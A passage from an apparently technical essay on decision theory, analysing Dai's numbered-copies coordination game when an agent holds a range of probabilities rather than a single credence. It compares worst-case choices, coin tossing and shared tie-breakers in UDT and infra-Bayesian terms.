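The calculation below does not come from these works, none of which considers Dai's numbered-copies game. As before, let r be the probability that the run with input 2 returns B. For the run with input 1, returning A is then worth 20r and returning B is worth 20(1 − r). Suppose M gives the same range for r whether this run is evaluating A or B. The last column shows the value of choosing between A and B by tossing a fair coin that is independent of the other run.

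| Range for r | A at worst | B at worst | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 12 | 2 | 10 |

If r can have any value from 0 to 1, each letter has a worst-case value of 0, so the two still tie. With an alphabetical tie-breaker, both runs return A and earn nothing. The same happens with any range centred on one half, such as 0.4 to 0.6, because swapping the letters leaves the range unchanged.

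Worst-case reasoning gives the runs a reason to toss coins if they can. A run that picks its letter by coin toss matches the other run's letter half the time, whatever r is. This guarantees an average of 10, half of what the runs could win.

The run with input 1 can choose without a precise number if its probability that the other run returns B ranges from 0.6 to 0.9. A is then worth at least 12, which is more than the coin or B can guarantee, so the run returns A. The run with input 2 needs a matching range of 0.6 to 0.9 for the other run returning A. It then returns B, and the two runs earn 20. But if M gives both runs a range of 0.6 to 0.9 for the other run returning B, both return A and earn nothing.

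If the runs cannot toss coins, the worst-case rule picks A when the midpoint of the range for r is above one half and B when it is below. A single credence at the midpoint would lead to the same choice. With a range, M therefore does not need to give an exact probability, but it must still favour one letter, and it must favour opposite letters for the two runs.

Dai's symmetry argument therefore applies to ranges as much as to single credences. The difference between the runs has to come from whatever narrows the range. In evidence logic, it might come from small differences in length between proofs about input 1 and proofs about input 2. This would be a version of Nesov's slight tilt, and it would help only if it led both runs to favour the same history. Knowing a shared tie-breaker would be more reliable. An infra-Bayesian agent that compares whole mappings also needs that tie-breaker,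 as UDT1.1 does.
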